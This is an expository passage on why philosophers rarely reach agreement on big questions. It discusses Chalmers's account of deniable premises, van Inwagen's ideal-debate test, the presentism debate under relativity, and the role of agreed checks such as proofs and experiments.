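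A similar answer can be given in the case of Hume. Even if an inference can be rational without guaranteeing its conclusion, we still need to know why observing a thousand green emeralds makes it probable that the next one will be green. Hume considered the reply that such inferences have worked well so far, and objected that this reply relies on the same kind of inference. Rejecting the demand for logical certainty does not answer his objection.

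Critics also complain that Stoljar's solutions are merely negative. He answers that when three claims conflict, any solution must reject or modify at least one, and that giving up a false limit opens up new possibilities. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, suggest that both sides may be right, because a result can be progress but only a small amount. If philosophers had shown that behaviour determines meaning, they would have had the beginnings of a theory of meaning. They showed instead that it does not, and so learned nothing about what does, although some other negative results are informative.

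They also discuss accounts that measure progress by the number and importance of unsolved problems. On such accounts, a tradition or even an individual sets the standards for what counts as a problem or a solution, so philosophers with lenient standards can truthfully report a lot of progress. Stoljar's argument is vulnerable here because the more finely he distinguishes problems, the more solved ones he will find, even if opinion on the broad choices has not changed.

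### How much of the failure remains

These two effects refute the claim that philosophers never solve anything. They also show that it is a mistake to infer a lack of progress from the fact that philosophy's current questions are unsettled. If "philosophy" is used as broadly as it was in Newton's time, its successes include physics, and most of the apparent failure may disappear.

The departure of solved questions explains much less of the failure to agree on the big questions of the last two centuries. None of the later sciences has settled whether the will is free, whether the mind is wholly physical or what makes acts right. Stoljar can show that the reasons philosophers give have changed, and that some old arguments are no longer viable. But scientists have replaced their detailed questions too, and they have still come to agree on broad ones, such as whether living things share a common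 ancestor. Philosophers have abandoned Descartes's theory of matter but still disagree about whether the mind is something beyond the body.

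## Why do philosophical arguments rarely force opponents to agree?

Mathematicians settle their disputes by proof, and natural scientists settle theirs by observation and experiment. Philosophers mostly rely on argument, which has much less power to compel agreement. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* Chalmers explains that almost every philosophical argument for a strong conclusion has some premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment.

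### Consensus premises and decisive arguments

Russell once said that the point of philosophy is to start with something that hardly seems worth stating and to end with something so paradoxical that nobody will believe it. Mathematicians do something like this all the time. For example, anyone who accepts the ordinary rules of arithmetic can follow a short proof that there are infinitely many primes, and cannot then deny the conclusion without giving up arithmetic.

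Chalmers calls a premise a *consensus premise* if a community regards it as undeniable or thinks that denying it has enormous drawbacks. A few outliers may still deny it. A *decisive argument* uses only consensus premises and inferences with the same status. For most purposes one can focus on the premises, because one can rewrite a doubtful inference as an extra premise. For example, someone who infers that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has can add the premise that the future will resemble the past.

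Both definitions concern a community's attitudes. A community may treat a false claim as undeniable, and half its members may reject a true premise.

Philosophers can draw on many premises that are widely accepted, such as mathematical theorems and the results of well-replicated experiments. But strong philosophical conclusions almost never follow from these alone. Another claim, a *bridging premise*, has to connect the scientific or formal result with the conclusion, and opponents can usually deny it. Presentism, for example, is the view that only what is happening now exists. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the theory makes one of them right. This refutes presentism only if we also assume that there is no single present unless physicists can identify it. A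 presentist can reply that there is a single present that physicists cannot detect.

Chalmers counts this as one of the better cases. Physics has made presentism harder to defend, and Gödel's theorem has done the same to some accounts of mathematics, but serious philosophers still defend modified versions of these views. In the philosophy of mind, the premises that connect findings in neuroscience and psychology to philosophical conclusions have mostly been as controversial as the conclusions themselves. Scientific and formal results have produced consensus even less often in ethics and the theory of knowledge.

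People can also stop agreeing on a premise once somebody draws a philosophical conclusion from it. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) examines Lewis and van Inwagen's claim that philosophy contains no knockdown arguments. Ballantyne points out that philosophers often write as if they had proved their conclusions, and argues that if there are knockdown arguments outside philosophy, there must be some inside it. One objection, from an abstract on PhilArchive, is that an argument nobody would dispute elsewhere may beg the question when a philosopher uses it. For example, I can prove to a removal firm that a room contains an object made of parts by pointing to a chair in it. The same argument wouldn't prove this to van Inwagen, because he holds that there are no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of chairs.

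### Running an argument backwards

An opponent who denies a premise often does so because of the conclusion. A well-known argument against physicalism, which Chalmers himself has defended, concerns zombies. In this debate a zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that has no conscious experience. Reduced to two premises, the argument is:

- **A.** Zombies are conceivable, in the sense that we can imagine them in detail without contradicting ourselves.
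- **B.** If zombies are conceivable, the mind is not wholly physical.
- **C.** Therefore, the mind is not wholly physical.

B rests on the ideas that whatever we can coherently conceive of is possible, and that if the mind were wholly physical, an exact copy of a person's body would have to have a mind too.

The argument is *valid*, which means that C cannot be false if A and B are both true. A dualist who accepts A and B can therefore conclude C, but a physicalist who is sure that C is false can use the same argument to conclude that A or B is false. Philosophers sum this up by saying that one person's *modus ponens* is another person's *modus tollens*. *Modus ponens* is the inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", and *modus tollens* is the inference from "not Q" and "if P then Q" to "not P".

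The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about zombies. About 23 per cent of respondents thought zombies possible, as the argument for dualism requires. Another 36 per cent thought them conceivable but not possible, and so rejected the premise that whatever is conceivable is possible. A further 16 per cent rejected the premise that zombies are conceivable. The rest gave some other answer. So about half the respondents avoided the dualist conclusion, but they disagreed about which premise was wrong.

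A little arithmetic shows how much freedom an opponent has. Call the probability that someone gives to a claim their *credence* in it. In a valid argument the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With two premises this gives

credence in C ≥ credence in A + credence in B − 1

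Suppose a physicalist has never considered A and B together, and gives A 90 per cent, B 80 per cent and C only 5 per cent. These credences are incoherent. A and B together entail C, so anyone with those credences in A and B must give C at least 70 per cent. The physicalist has to change at least one of the three credences, but can do so in many ways.

| Response | A | B | C | Minimum for C, given A and B |
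|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the argument | 90% | 80% | 5% | 70% |
| Accept the conclusion | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Reject B | 90% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Compromise | 70% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Each of the three responses is coherent, and each requires the same total change, 65 percentage points. Someone who keeps C at 5 per cent and A at 90 can give B at most 15 per cent, and can remain a physicalist. Validity determines the total change but not how to divide it between the premises and the conclusion. An agnostic who began with C at 50 per cent would need to change by only 20 points.

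Longer arguments are weaker still. If a reader is 90 per cent confident in each of five premises, the argument guarantees its conclusion a probability of only 50 per cent, because the five 10 per cent chances of error can add up to 50. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59 per cent. With 99 per cent confidence in each premise, the guaranteed probability would be 95 per cent. Mathematicians can build long proofs because they are almost certain of their axioms and of each step.

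Running an argument backwards, by rejecting a premise because the conclusion seems false, is sensible when one has less reason to believe the premise than to reject the conclusion. Scientists have overturned some very firm convictions of common sense, including the conviction that "now" means the same for everybody. But Thomas Kelly argues that the special theory of relativity deserves more credence than even the most sophisticated theories in ontology, the study of what exists. The relevant experts generally accept relativity, while no systematic ontological theory has anything like that support. If such a theory implies that there are no chairs, it is often more reasonable to doubt the theory than to doubt that chairs exist.

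### How views survive their refutations

Denying a premise usually commits a philosopher to a new claim. A physicalist who admits that zombies are conceivable but insists that they are impossible has to explain why they *seem* possible. One explanation is that we think about our own experiences using concepts so different from our concepts of the brain that we fail to see that both are about the same thing. A physicalist who accepts this explanation holds a more complicated view than the one the zombie argument was meant to refute, but is still a physicalist.

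Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, have adapted in a similar way. On a simple version of the theory, a surgeon should kill one healthy patient if that patient's organs would save five others. Nearly everyone finds this monstrous. Two-level utilitarians answer that surgeons should follow a firm rule against killing patients rather than calculate case by case, because surgeons who calculated would produce less well-being overall.

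In the debate about free will, Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose a man decides by himself to commit a crime, but a device in his brain would have made him commit it if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, so the device does nothing, and he seems responsible even though he could not have avoided the crime. Many philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility had relied on this principle, but not all of them changed their minds. Some became source incompatibilists, who hold that determinism threatens responsibility because it would put the ultimate source of our actions outside us.

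Chalmers calls the result sophisticated disagreement. Arguments eliminate crude versions of a view, and refined versions replace them. Opponents then attack the refined versions, and the process repeats on a smaller scale. He compares the surviving views to the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure with intricate detail at every level of magnification. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he used the image of a Swiss cheese, in which the holes are combinations of claims that arguments have ruled out and the remaining cheese leaves plenty of room for both physicalists and dualists. This would explain how philosophers can keep producing good objections while the broad division of opinion hardly changes.

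Arguments do change some minds. Chalmers has the impression, though no figures, that he and Andy Clark won more people over to the extended mind than he ever did with his arguments against physicalism. The extended mind is the thesis that a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind. Few people had a settled opinion about it beforehand, so we would expect them to be easier to persuade, since they had less to revise.

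The Harvard philosopher Burton Dreben once told Chalmers that "great philosophers don't argue". Chalmers took him to mean that readers find arguments so easy to rebut that they never consider the thesis, so it is better to state the thesis and develop it. Chalmers admits that he has never managed to follow this advice.

### The arguments that nearly everyone accepts

To see how rare decisive arguments are, Chalmers asked philosophers in an informal internet survey to name arguments that almost all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. Besides Gettier's and Frankfurt's arguments, the candidates included the organ-donation argument against simple utilitarianism, Russell's refutation of Frege's axiom, the argument from evil against the existence of God, and Descartes's argument that he must exist because he is thinking.

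Most of these arguments have negative conclusions, and the views they reject are fairly specific. Chalmers found only four positive conclusions: Descartes's conclusion that he exists, Hilary Putnam's thesis that what our words mean depends partly on our surroundings, Kripke's thesis that some truths we learn from experience could not have been otherwise, and atheism. Of these, only atheism clearly answers a big question, and neither atheism nor Putnam's thesis has near-universal support. In the 2009 survey, only 51 per cent of respondents accepted the thesis about the content of thoughts that corresponds to Putnam's.

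Gettier's argument shows why negative conclusions are easier to establish. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is justified and true, but it seems not to be knowledge.

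The view that knowledge is justified true belief covers every possible case, so one exception refutes it. Gettier needed only judgements about Smith as premises, and most people share those judgements whatever theory of knowledge they prefer. An opponent can still reject them, as some of the 24 per cent who chose "justified true belief" in 2020 may do, but has little reason to do so apart from the theory under attack.

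Philosophers cannot establish what knowledge is by this method, because they would have to eliminate every rival account, and the rivals can return in refined versions. After 1963, philosophers proposed many further conditions that a justified true belief must meet to count as knowledge, and critics answered with new counterexamples.

Chalmers concedes that the distinction between positive and negative conclusions is not very sharp. "The mind is not wholly physical" is negative in form, but it would answer a big question. How much an argument rules out matters more than whether its conclusion contains a "not". The organ-donation argument rules out one simple theory and leaves hundreds of others, including some utilitarian ones. The zombie argument, if it worked, would rule out every version of physicalism.

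The survey is weak evidence by itself, because Chalmers asked for examples and did not measure how many philosophers accept each one. But the respondents were trying to think of successes, and they could hardly name any that settled a big question.

### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

An argument may fail to convince philosophers because of a fault in the argument or a fault in the philosophers. Van Inwagen proposed a test of an argument's success that is meant to exclude faults in the audience. He presented it in his 2003 Gifford Lectures, published in 2006 as *The Problem of Evil*.

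Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, report that van Inwagen rejects the view that a successful argument must be able to convert a rational opponent. He considers this standard too high because he doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational. He models his own test on a formal debate, in which the speakers try to convince the audience rather than each other.

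Hu, in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, describes a test in which an argument succeeds if its defender can use it to convince an ideal audience of the conclusion, while an equally able opponent raises every possible objection. Both debaters have the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, and they are honest, endlessly patient and free to take as long as they like. The audience has the same qualities and no initial leaning towards either side. According to the summary in the Gifford Archives, the argument fails if its defender cannot convince the audience even with unlimited time.

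Van Inwagen draws his ideal audience from our own time and culture, so its members share our common beliefs, including any false ones. A successful argument can therefore have a false conclusion. He allows that an argument for infinite space might have convinced an ideal audience in the eighteenth century but would not convince one now.

Van Inwagen thinks that no well-known argument for a substantive philosophical thesis could convert ideal agnostics. Able and well-informed people have long debated these arguments in conditions he considers close enough to ideal. He infers that if one of the arguments could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would very likely have won more assent among philosophers than any substantive thesis has. Daly's *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement* quotes an even bleaker statement by van Inwagen from 2008, that in metaphysics "there is no information and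 there are no established facts to be learned", apart from facts about what people have thought.

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject both van Inwagen's test and what he infers from actual disagreement. Their objection to the test, as Hu reconstructs it, begins with the best argument one could wish for, an obviously valid one that derives a substantive philosophical conclusion from a few generally known facts. Ideal reasoners would know these facts and, as perfect logicians, would already have drawn the conclusion. None of them would be agnostic about it, so even the best possible argument could not convert anyone and would fail van Inwagen's test.

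Hu replies that people can know two things without considering them together. Most of us know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people send flowers to graves, but few have concluded that people send plants' reproductive organs to graves. An ideal agnostic might have perfect logic but only an ordinary ability to bring facts together. Kelly and McGrath could answer that an audience with unlimited patience would work through every combination. Hu suggests that van Inwagen should give the audience unlimited time only once the debate begins.

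This repair gives the audience a reason to be agnostic at the start, but it does not support the inference from actual disagreement.

Chalmers agrees with Kelly and McGrath about that inference, saying that human beings are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what an ideal audience would conclude. Van Inwagen's own reason for rejecting the stricter standard also counts against him. If a successful argument need not convert determined opponents, their continued disagreement is weak evidence that no argument has succeeded. Van Inwagen could answer that a successful argument should still win over the profession in time, because every generation of students includes many agnostics, but students are not ideal reasoners either.

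We also have no neutral way to find out what the ideal audience would decide. Van Inwagen thinks it would remain unconvinced by the argument from evil, but the philosopher Louise Antony thinks the argument succeeds. A theist who reviewed *Being, Freedom, and Method* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with van Inwagen, but admits that one would predict this of a theist. He suggests that "only God has a real chance of knowing" what such an audience would conclude.

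Chalmers also considers a more modest standard that avoids some of this guesswork. An argument meets it if it would persuade all *competent* agnostics, where competence is a level of rationality that many living philosophers reach. The most capable philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions roughly as much as other philosophers do. This suggests that most arguments for positive answers fail this standard, even if they would persuade ideal reasoners.

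### Failing to persuade and failing to justify

An argument can give someone a good reason to believe its conclusion even if it doesn't persuade others. The physicalist who lowered their credence in B to 15 per cent was coherent, but coherence is a very weak requirement. Someone who gives 5 per cent credence to the claim that smoking causes cancer can also be coherent, if they give a low enough credence to the reliability of medical research. Whether it is reasonable to deny a premise depends on the evidence for it, which the arithmetic does not include.

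Chalmers still thinks philosophical arguments can be worthwhile. He believes individuals can know the answer to a disputed question, and if so, some may have learned it from an argument with a premise that opponents can deny. Such a premise does not make an argument circular. If the premise has support that does not depend on the conclusion, the argument has what he calls dialectical power and may well persuade an agnostic. Philosophers on opposite sides can often agree that an argument is good in this sense.

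John Keller uses the same idea in a rival account of success. In his contribution to *Being, Freedom, and Method*, he proposes that an argument succeeds for a reasoner if that reasoner knows it to be sound, so the same argument can succeed for one person and fail for another. Hu finds accounts that depend on real audiences counter-intuitive, because they would make Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a success for mathematicians and a failure for politicians who cannot follow it. *Philosophical success* (Hanna 2015) also replaces van Inwagen's criterion, with one under which philosophical arguments can succeed and the argument from evil is not obviously a failure.

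Even if an argument can justify a belief without persuading opponents, the disagreement is still uncomfortable for the people involved. In *Quam dilecta*, van Inwagen asks how he can be justified in believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, a formidable philosopher, understood every argument he could offer and rejected the belief. Van Inwagen kept the belief anyway. If he was right to, then at least one of them failed to respond correctly to reasons they both understood, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

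### A cause or a description?

Premise deniability may seem to restate the problem. A consensus premise is one that the community will not deny, so if philosophers knew of a decisive argument for physicalism, nearly all of them would by definition be physicalists. Saying that they disagree because they have no decisive arguments is therefore close to saying that they disagree because nothing has made them agree. Chalmers acknowledges that his explanation "stays fairly close to the surface".

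This explanation is not completely empty. Philosophers could have failed to agree because they kept making logical mistakes, or because nobody had assembled premises that everyone already accepted. If Chalmers is right, the main trouble is that the premises philosophers agree on are not enough to settle the big questions. People can also come to agree without a decisive argument, as philosophers did about slavery.

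But deniability fails the contrast test because it describes a difference between philosophy and science without explaining it. It doesn't explain why premises about the mind are easier to deny than premises about the planets, which people could also deny for most of history.

Scientists, like philosophers, can reject an argument's conclusion and then choose which premise to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, and later Quine, pointed out that a scientific theory yields predictions only in combination with background assumptions. When a prediction fails, a scientist can therefore keep the theory and reject one of the assumptions. This is known as the *Duhem–Quine thesis*.

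Astronomers have done this with good results. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, they rejected the assumption that they knew all the large planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, some proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. A defender of Newton could have kept proposing unseen matter, but other astronomers would no longer have taken the suggestion seriously.

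Chalmers thinks that revising a theory to escape an objection works more often in philosophy than in science. Scientists share standards for inferring theories from evidence, and by these standards many revised theories are untenable even though they are consistent with the data. In philosophy, a revised theory is usually both consistent and tenable. Critics may accuse its defenders of clinging to a degenerating research programme, one they revise only to escape objections, but in philosophy the accusation is hard to prove.

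Chalmers finds few cases in which many philosophical arguments together achieved what a single argument could not, as many experiments do in science. The rejection of sense data may be one. The reason may be that the arguments' chances of being sound are not independent. Suppose a physicalist gives dualism a 5 per cent chance of being true and hears five arguments for it, each of which seems to have a 4 per cent chance of being sound. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one argument was sound would be about 18 per cent, and dualism would have to be at least that probable. But a sound argument has a true conclusion, so each of the five can be sound only if dualism is true. The physicalist can therefore coherently hold that the chance that any of them is sound is at most 5 per cent. Experimenters make this kind of response harder by using different instruments and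 methods, so that anyone who rejects all their results has to suppose several unrelated faults.

Chalmers considers two reasons why shared standards produce much less agreement in philosophy than in science. Philosophers may apply laxer standards than scientists, in which case stricter ones might bring more agreement. He finds it more plausible that inferences which meet scientific standards support philosophical conclusions less strongly than scientific ones. If so, stricter standards would leave philosophers with fewer acceptable arguments and no more agreement. The cause must then be something about the questions, such as how far they are from anything we can observe.

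## Does distance from observation explain the disagreement?

Astronomers looked for the planet Vulcan through telescopes, and their failure to find it was evidence against its existence. Philosophers can rarely run a comparable test, because rival philosophical theories usually predict the same observations. A physicalist and a dualist, for example, expect the same brain scans and the same behaviour, so a better scanner would not settle their disagreement. Many people think this is the obvious reason why philosophers disagree. A journalist quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2017) also used it to explain why philosophers seem to him more aggressive than scientists. He wrote that philosophers' clashes are "battles of wits" because data cannot settle them.

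### Quine's web

The usual picture of how far a belief can be from observation comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine held that experience can support or count against our statements only as a group, and rejected the assumption that each statement about the world has its own set of supporting and opposing experiences. He compared everything we believe, from geography to physics and logic, to a man-made fabric, which philosophers now usually call a web, that touches experience only along its edges. As the Duhem–Quine thesis implies, an unexpected experience leaves us a lot of choice about which beliefs to change.

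Quine gives the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street as an example of one near the edge. If we walked down the street and saw only wooden houses, we would drop that belief and leave our theory of optics alone. The laws of physics and logic and claims about what kinds of things exist lie further in, because hardly any particular experience would make us revise them rather than something else. We could keep even the belief about Elm Street by saying we had hallucinated. Quine also thought no belief was immune to revision, and pointed out that people had proposed changing a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

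Quine put questions about what exists on a par with those of natural science, and he did not use the web to separate philosophy from science. He regarded even physical objects as posits, which we accept because they help us to organise and predict experience. In the middle of the web, he thought, we try to keep our laws simple and to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible. Theoretical physicists work there too, so anyone who uses the web to explain why philosophers disagree has to say why physicists agree so much more.

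### A present that nobody can detect

The dispute about presentism, the view that only the present exists, shows how philosophers can accept a scientific result and still disagree about what follows from it. In *The fate of presentism in modern physics*, Wüthrich (2012) sets out the argument from Einstein's special theory of relativity. To find out which distant events are happening now, an observer can send a flash of light to a faraway mirror and time its return. If the flash leaves at noon and comes back at two o'clock, it reached the mirror at one. Another observer, moving relative to the first, can follow the same procedure and get a different answer about what was happening at the mirror at one o'clock, even though neither has made a mistake.

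The size of the discrepancy is

difference in years = distance in light years × (relative speed ÷ speed of light)

On Earth, the disagreement over what is happening now is far too small to notice. But the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour is about 4.6 billionths of the speed of light, and two people whose speeds differ by that much disagree by about four days over what is happening in Andromeda now.

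In the 1960s Wim Rietdijk and Hilary Putnam independently turned this into an argument against presentism. Suppose a presentist on Earth believes that someone in Andromeda is now starting to walk towards us. If we ignore the galaxy's own motion, events on Earth that the presentist expects in four days are happening now by the walker's reckoning. If the walker exists, and whatever is happening now for the walker exists too, then part of the presentist's future already exists. With suitable choices of speed and distance, the same reasoning covers every event, past or future.

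Kit Fine avoids this conclusion by making existence relative to an observer's motion. Wüthrich considers this a very serious drawback, since two people passing in the street would differ over almost everything that exists. Many presentists prefer to say that one of the competing "nows" is real but undetectable. Arthur Prior, a logician who defended presentism, wrote that physics has shown only that in some cases we can never "physically find out" whether something is actually happening.

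To refute Prior, a critic needs a bridging premise, the second in this argument:

1. No physical procedure could detect a privileged present.
2. If no physical procedure could detect something, it does not exist.
3. Presentism requires a privileged present.
4. Therefore, presentism is false.

Physicists can support only the opening premise. The bridging premise is philosophical, and it is too strong, because cosmologists believe in galaxies so distant that no signal leaving them now will ever reach us. A more cautious critic would say that we should believe in undetectable things only with good reason, such as a well-supported theory that implies them. This principle allows for the distant galaxies but still requires the presentist to give a reason.

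The dispute is then about what counts as a good enough reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, presentists can adopt a *neo-Lorentzian* theory, named after the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. In this theory there is a true present, but motion distorts clocks and measuring rods so that they always hide it. The theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so no experiment can decide between them. Balashov and Janssen, in *Presentism and Relativity*, object that it turns a central fact of physics into a coincidence: the laws for quite different kinds of matter all have the mathematical property that hides the true present. In the standard interpretation of relativity, they share this property because of the geometry of space and time.

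That is a serious objection, and most specialists accept something like it. But a presentist can admit that the theory explains less and still think it worth holding. Presentists usually appeal to common sense, on which they think only the present is real. Wüthrich has only weak intuitions about this. He also finds it odd that humans evolved intuitions that depend on something nobody can detect, and suspects that such intuitions merely suited creatures that move slowly. Someone with stronger intuitions will weigh them differently, and the two sides have no shared way to decide how much they should count. A few philosophers refuse to weigh them against physics at all. According to Curtis and Robson (2016), the argument assumes that metaphysics should be consistent with our best physical theories, and Prior is one of those who denied this.

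Observation could still help the presentist. Detecting a privileged present would refute special relativity as it stands, and some philosophers hope that quantum mechanics will turn out to require such a present. But Prior would expect physicists to keep failing to detect one. In the 2009 survey, 16 per cent of philosophers favoured the family of views in which one moment is objectively present, 26 per cent favoured the rival family, and 58 per cent gave another answer.

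### Brain activity and free will

Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty with free will. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a dot moving around a clock when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity that began to build up about half a second before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. Some readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does, and that free will is therefore an illusion.

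This conclusion also requires that the early activity is a decision and that a decision is free only if a conscious urge starts it. Neuroscientists dispute whether the early activity is a decision, and better recordings may settle the question. But no recording could show that free decisions have to start with a conscious urge. Compatibilists can say that people act freely when they act for their own reasons, even if the process begins before they are aware of it.

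In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests that physics has had more influence than neuroscience on the big questions about the mind. There is good evidence that physical events have only physical causes, which counts against interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind moves the body. Many dualists have resisted even this argument. If they accepted it, philosophers would have ruled out one account of the mind without establishing another.

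### Mathematicians, physicists and economists

Distance from observation is not enough to cause lasting disagreement. If it were, mathematicians would disagree at least as much as philosophers. No observation bears on whether there are infinitely many primes, but mathematicians agree that there are because they have a proof.

Natural scientists have also agreed about things that nobody has seen. Around 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald still regarded atoms as at most a useful fiction. Jean Perrin then studied tiny grains suspended in water and found that they moved as they should if invisible molecules were hitting them, and Ostwald conceded that atoms exist. Nobody witnessed the asteroid impact that most palaeontologists blame for the extinction of the dinosaurs, but it left a crater in Mexico and a thin layer of the metal iridium in rocks around the world. Atoms are very small and the impact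 happened long ago, but rival theories about them predict different things that we can observe.

Interpretations of quantum mechanics mostly make the same predictions, and physicists disagree about them as philosophers do about philosophy. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports on a *Nature* survey that asked researchers what reality lies behind the theory's equations. More than 1,100 replied. According to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree What It Means* (2025), they agree about the mathematics and the predictions, but only 36 per cent chose the leading view, the Copenhagen interpretation, which gives measurement a central role. Another 15 per cent chose many-worlds, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. The Debrief reports that about 29 per cent of the Copenhagen interpretation's supporters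 think the wavefunction, the central mathematical object of quantum mechanics, represents something physically real, while 63 per cent think it only gives probabilities.

This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the same physicists agree when they predict a measurement and disagree when they interpret it. Stubbornness or a lack of intelligence would not explain that difference. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a similar diversity of views in every generation, so the disagreement does not come from a few older physicists resisting a new consensus. Philosophers are divided as well. SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, a blog post, cites the 2020 PhilPapers figures as 24 per cent agnostic, 22 per cent for theories with hidden variables and 19 per cent for many-worlds. The two surveys offered different options, so one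 cannot compare their percentages closely.

Chalmers would call the interpretation of quantum mechanics a philosophical question that arises within physics. That seems right, but it supports the diagnosis, because the most obvious similarity between this question and the question of presentism is that the rival answers to each predict the same results.

The social sciences create a different problem for the diagnosis. Chalmers credits the legal scholar Larry Solum with observing that social scientists are closer to their data than philosophers are, yet agree much less than natural scientists do. For example, New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Other economists examined payroll records from the same industry and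 found that it had. Both sides knew what to measure, but neither could observe what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

Chalmers suspects that the complexity of social systems explains much of the disagreement in the social sciences, and that complexity matters less in philosophy. Even when economists cannot isolate the effect of a higher minimum wage, they can say what evidence would show that it destroys jobs, but physicalists and dualists cannot name an experiment that would decide between them.

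### A new name for the problem?

Chalmers mainly objects that "distance from data" restates the problem without solving it. Mathematics and much of theoretical science are also remote from observation. A defender of the diagnosis can call the axioms of mathematics a kind of data, but then has to explain why philosophers have no comparable data.

Quine's explanation of his web metaphor makes the complaint stronger. He said that a statement's closeness to an experience reflects only how likely we are, in practice, to revise that statement rather than another when the experience conflicts with our beliefs. Saying that presentism is far from the edge of the web then means that people do not give it up in response to particular experiences, which is close to what the distance was supposed to explain.

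The best reply is that philosophers disagree because they lack an agreed *check* of any kind, not because their questions are far from observation. A check here is a procedure that opponents accept before they know its result, and that could go against either of them. Experiments and proofs both qualify. When Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 about the contradiction in Frege's system, Frege admitted it at once, although it damaged many years of his work. He could not dispute Russell's derivation without rejecting rules of logic that he relied on himself.

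An agreed check differs from a decisive argument because people can accept a procedure while they still disagree about the answer. We can therefore often tell in advance whether a question has a check, which makes the reply testable. If the reply is right, mathematicians should disagree about questions that proof can't settle, and philosophers should agree where they have proofs. Both seem to be true. Mathematicians agree that the standard axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, but people who want to settle it anyway have to argue for new axioms, which others can reject. Philosophers accept Lewis's result about conditionals, even if they draw different lessons from it.

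The reply meets half of the contrast test, because it identifies a check on answers that mathematicians and natural scientists usually have and philosophers usually lack. It also helps with particular questions, since a check requires something that depends on the answer and that both sides can examine. A planet's pull on its neighbours meets this requirement, but Prior's privileged present has no effect that a laboratory can detect. The reply does not explain, however, why nobody has found a proof or some other check for the big questions of philosophy, as mathematicians have for many of theirs.

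### What the newer methods can check

Over roughly the last century, philosophers have looked for better methods in formal logic, the analysis of language, careful description of experience, the study of gender, the traditions of other cultures, and experiments on how people make philosophical judgements. Chalmers thinks that all of these brought new insights but none brought agreement on the big questions. Descriptions of experience, for instance, are usually as easy to dispute as any other philosophical premise.

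Formal and empirical results have been most successful, mainly in areas close to their source. Empirical results sometimes bear strongly on metaphysics and the philosophy of science, where the questions concern the concrete world, and formal results sometimes bear strongly on the philosophy of logic and mathematics.

Formal results settle less in ethics and politics because a proof can establish what follows from a set of premises but usually not which premises to accept. In 1951, for example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Nobody who follows the proof disputes it, but people still disagree about which condition a fair method should violate, and the proof doesn't resolve that disagreement.

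A formal result can do more to resolve a disagreement when it leads to an experiment. Physicists long treated it as a matter of philosophical taste whether particles have hidden properties that fix the results of measurements in advance. In 1964 John Bell showed that if they do, and if nothing can influence anything else faster than light, there is a limit to how closely the results of certain distant measurements can match. Quantum mechanics predicts results that exceed this limit, and experimenters have repeatedly found them. Almost all physicists now reject theories that include hidden properties but rule out faster-than-light influence. Theories that allow both survived, as did many-worlds, so the experiments did not settle whether particles have hidden properties.

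Experiments on people's judgements can check what people believe about time. *There's No Time Like the Present* (2020) investigates how people's beliefs about whether past and future events exist relate to their preferences about when events should happen. Research like this could show whether presentism is common sense, as its defenders claim. But even if everybody were a presentist, that would support presentism only if common sense is reliable about time, which Wüthrich doubts. Chalmers thinks experimental philosophy has mostly made philosophers less confident of their answers.

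Even so, we may one day find a way to check answers to the big questions. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we would never know the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves characteristic lines in the spectrum of light, and Kirchhoff used them to identify metals in the sun's atmosphere. Comte had not realised that starlight already carried the evidence. Philosophers may be overlooking similar evidence about the mind or free will, but nobody has yet been able to say what it would be.

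## Can philosophers learn from their mistakes?

Philosophers have no agreed way to check their answers, so philosophical questions stay open. This may also keep philosophers from getting better at answering them, because people cannot learn from their mistakes without *feedback*, meaning a signal that shows whether an answer was right and does not depend on the reasoner's own opinion.

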